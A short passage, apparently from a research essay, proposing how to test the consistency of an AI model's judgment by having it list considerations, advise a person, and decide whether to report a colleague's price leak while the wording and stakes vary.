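Researchers would learn more by using several of these methods on the same cases. Suppose a model works as a purchasing agent and discovers that a colleague has leaked its employer's prices. Researchers could ask it to list what matters, have it advise a person in the same position, and then let it decide whether to report the leak. They could repeat all three tasks while varying the wording and how much damage the leak does. If the model's lists stay the same but its decisions change with the wording, it probably has trouble weighing the considerations or acting on them. If the lists change too, training it to be more decisive could just make it more confident in arbitrary choices.
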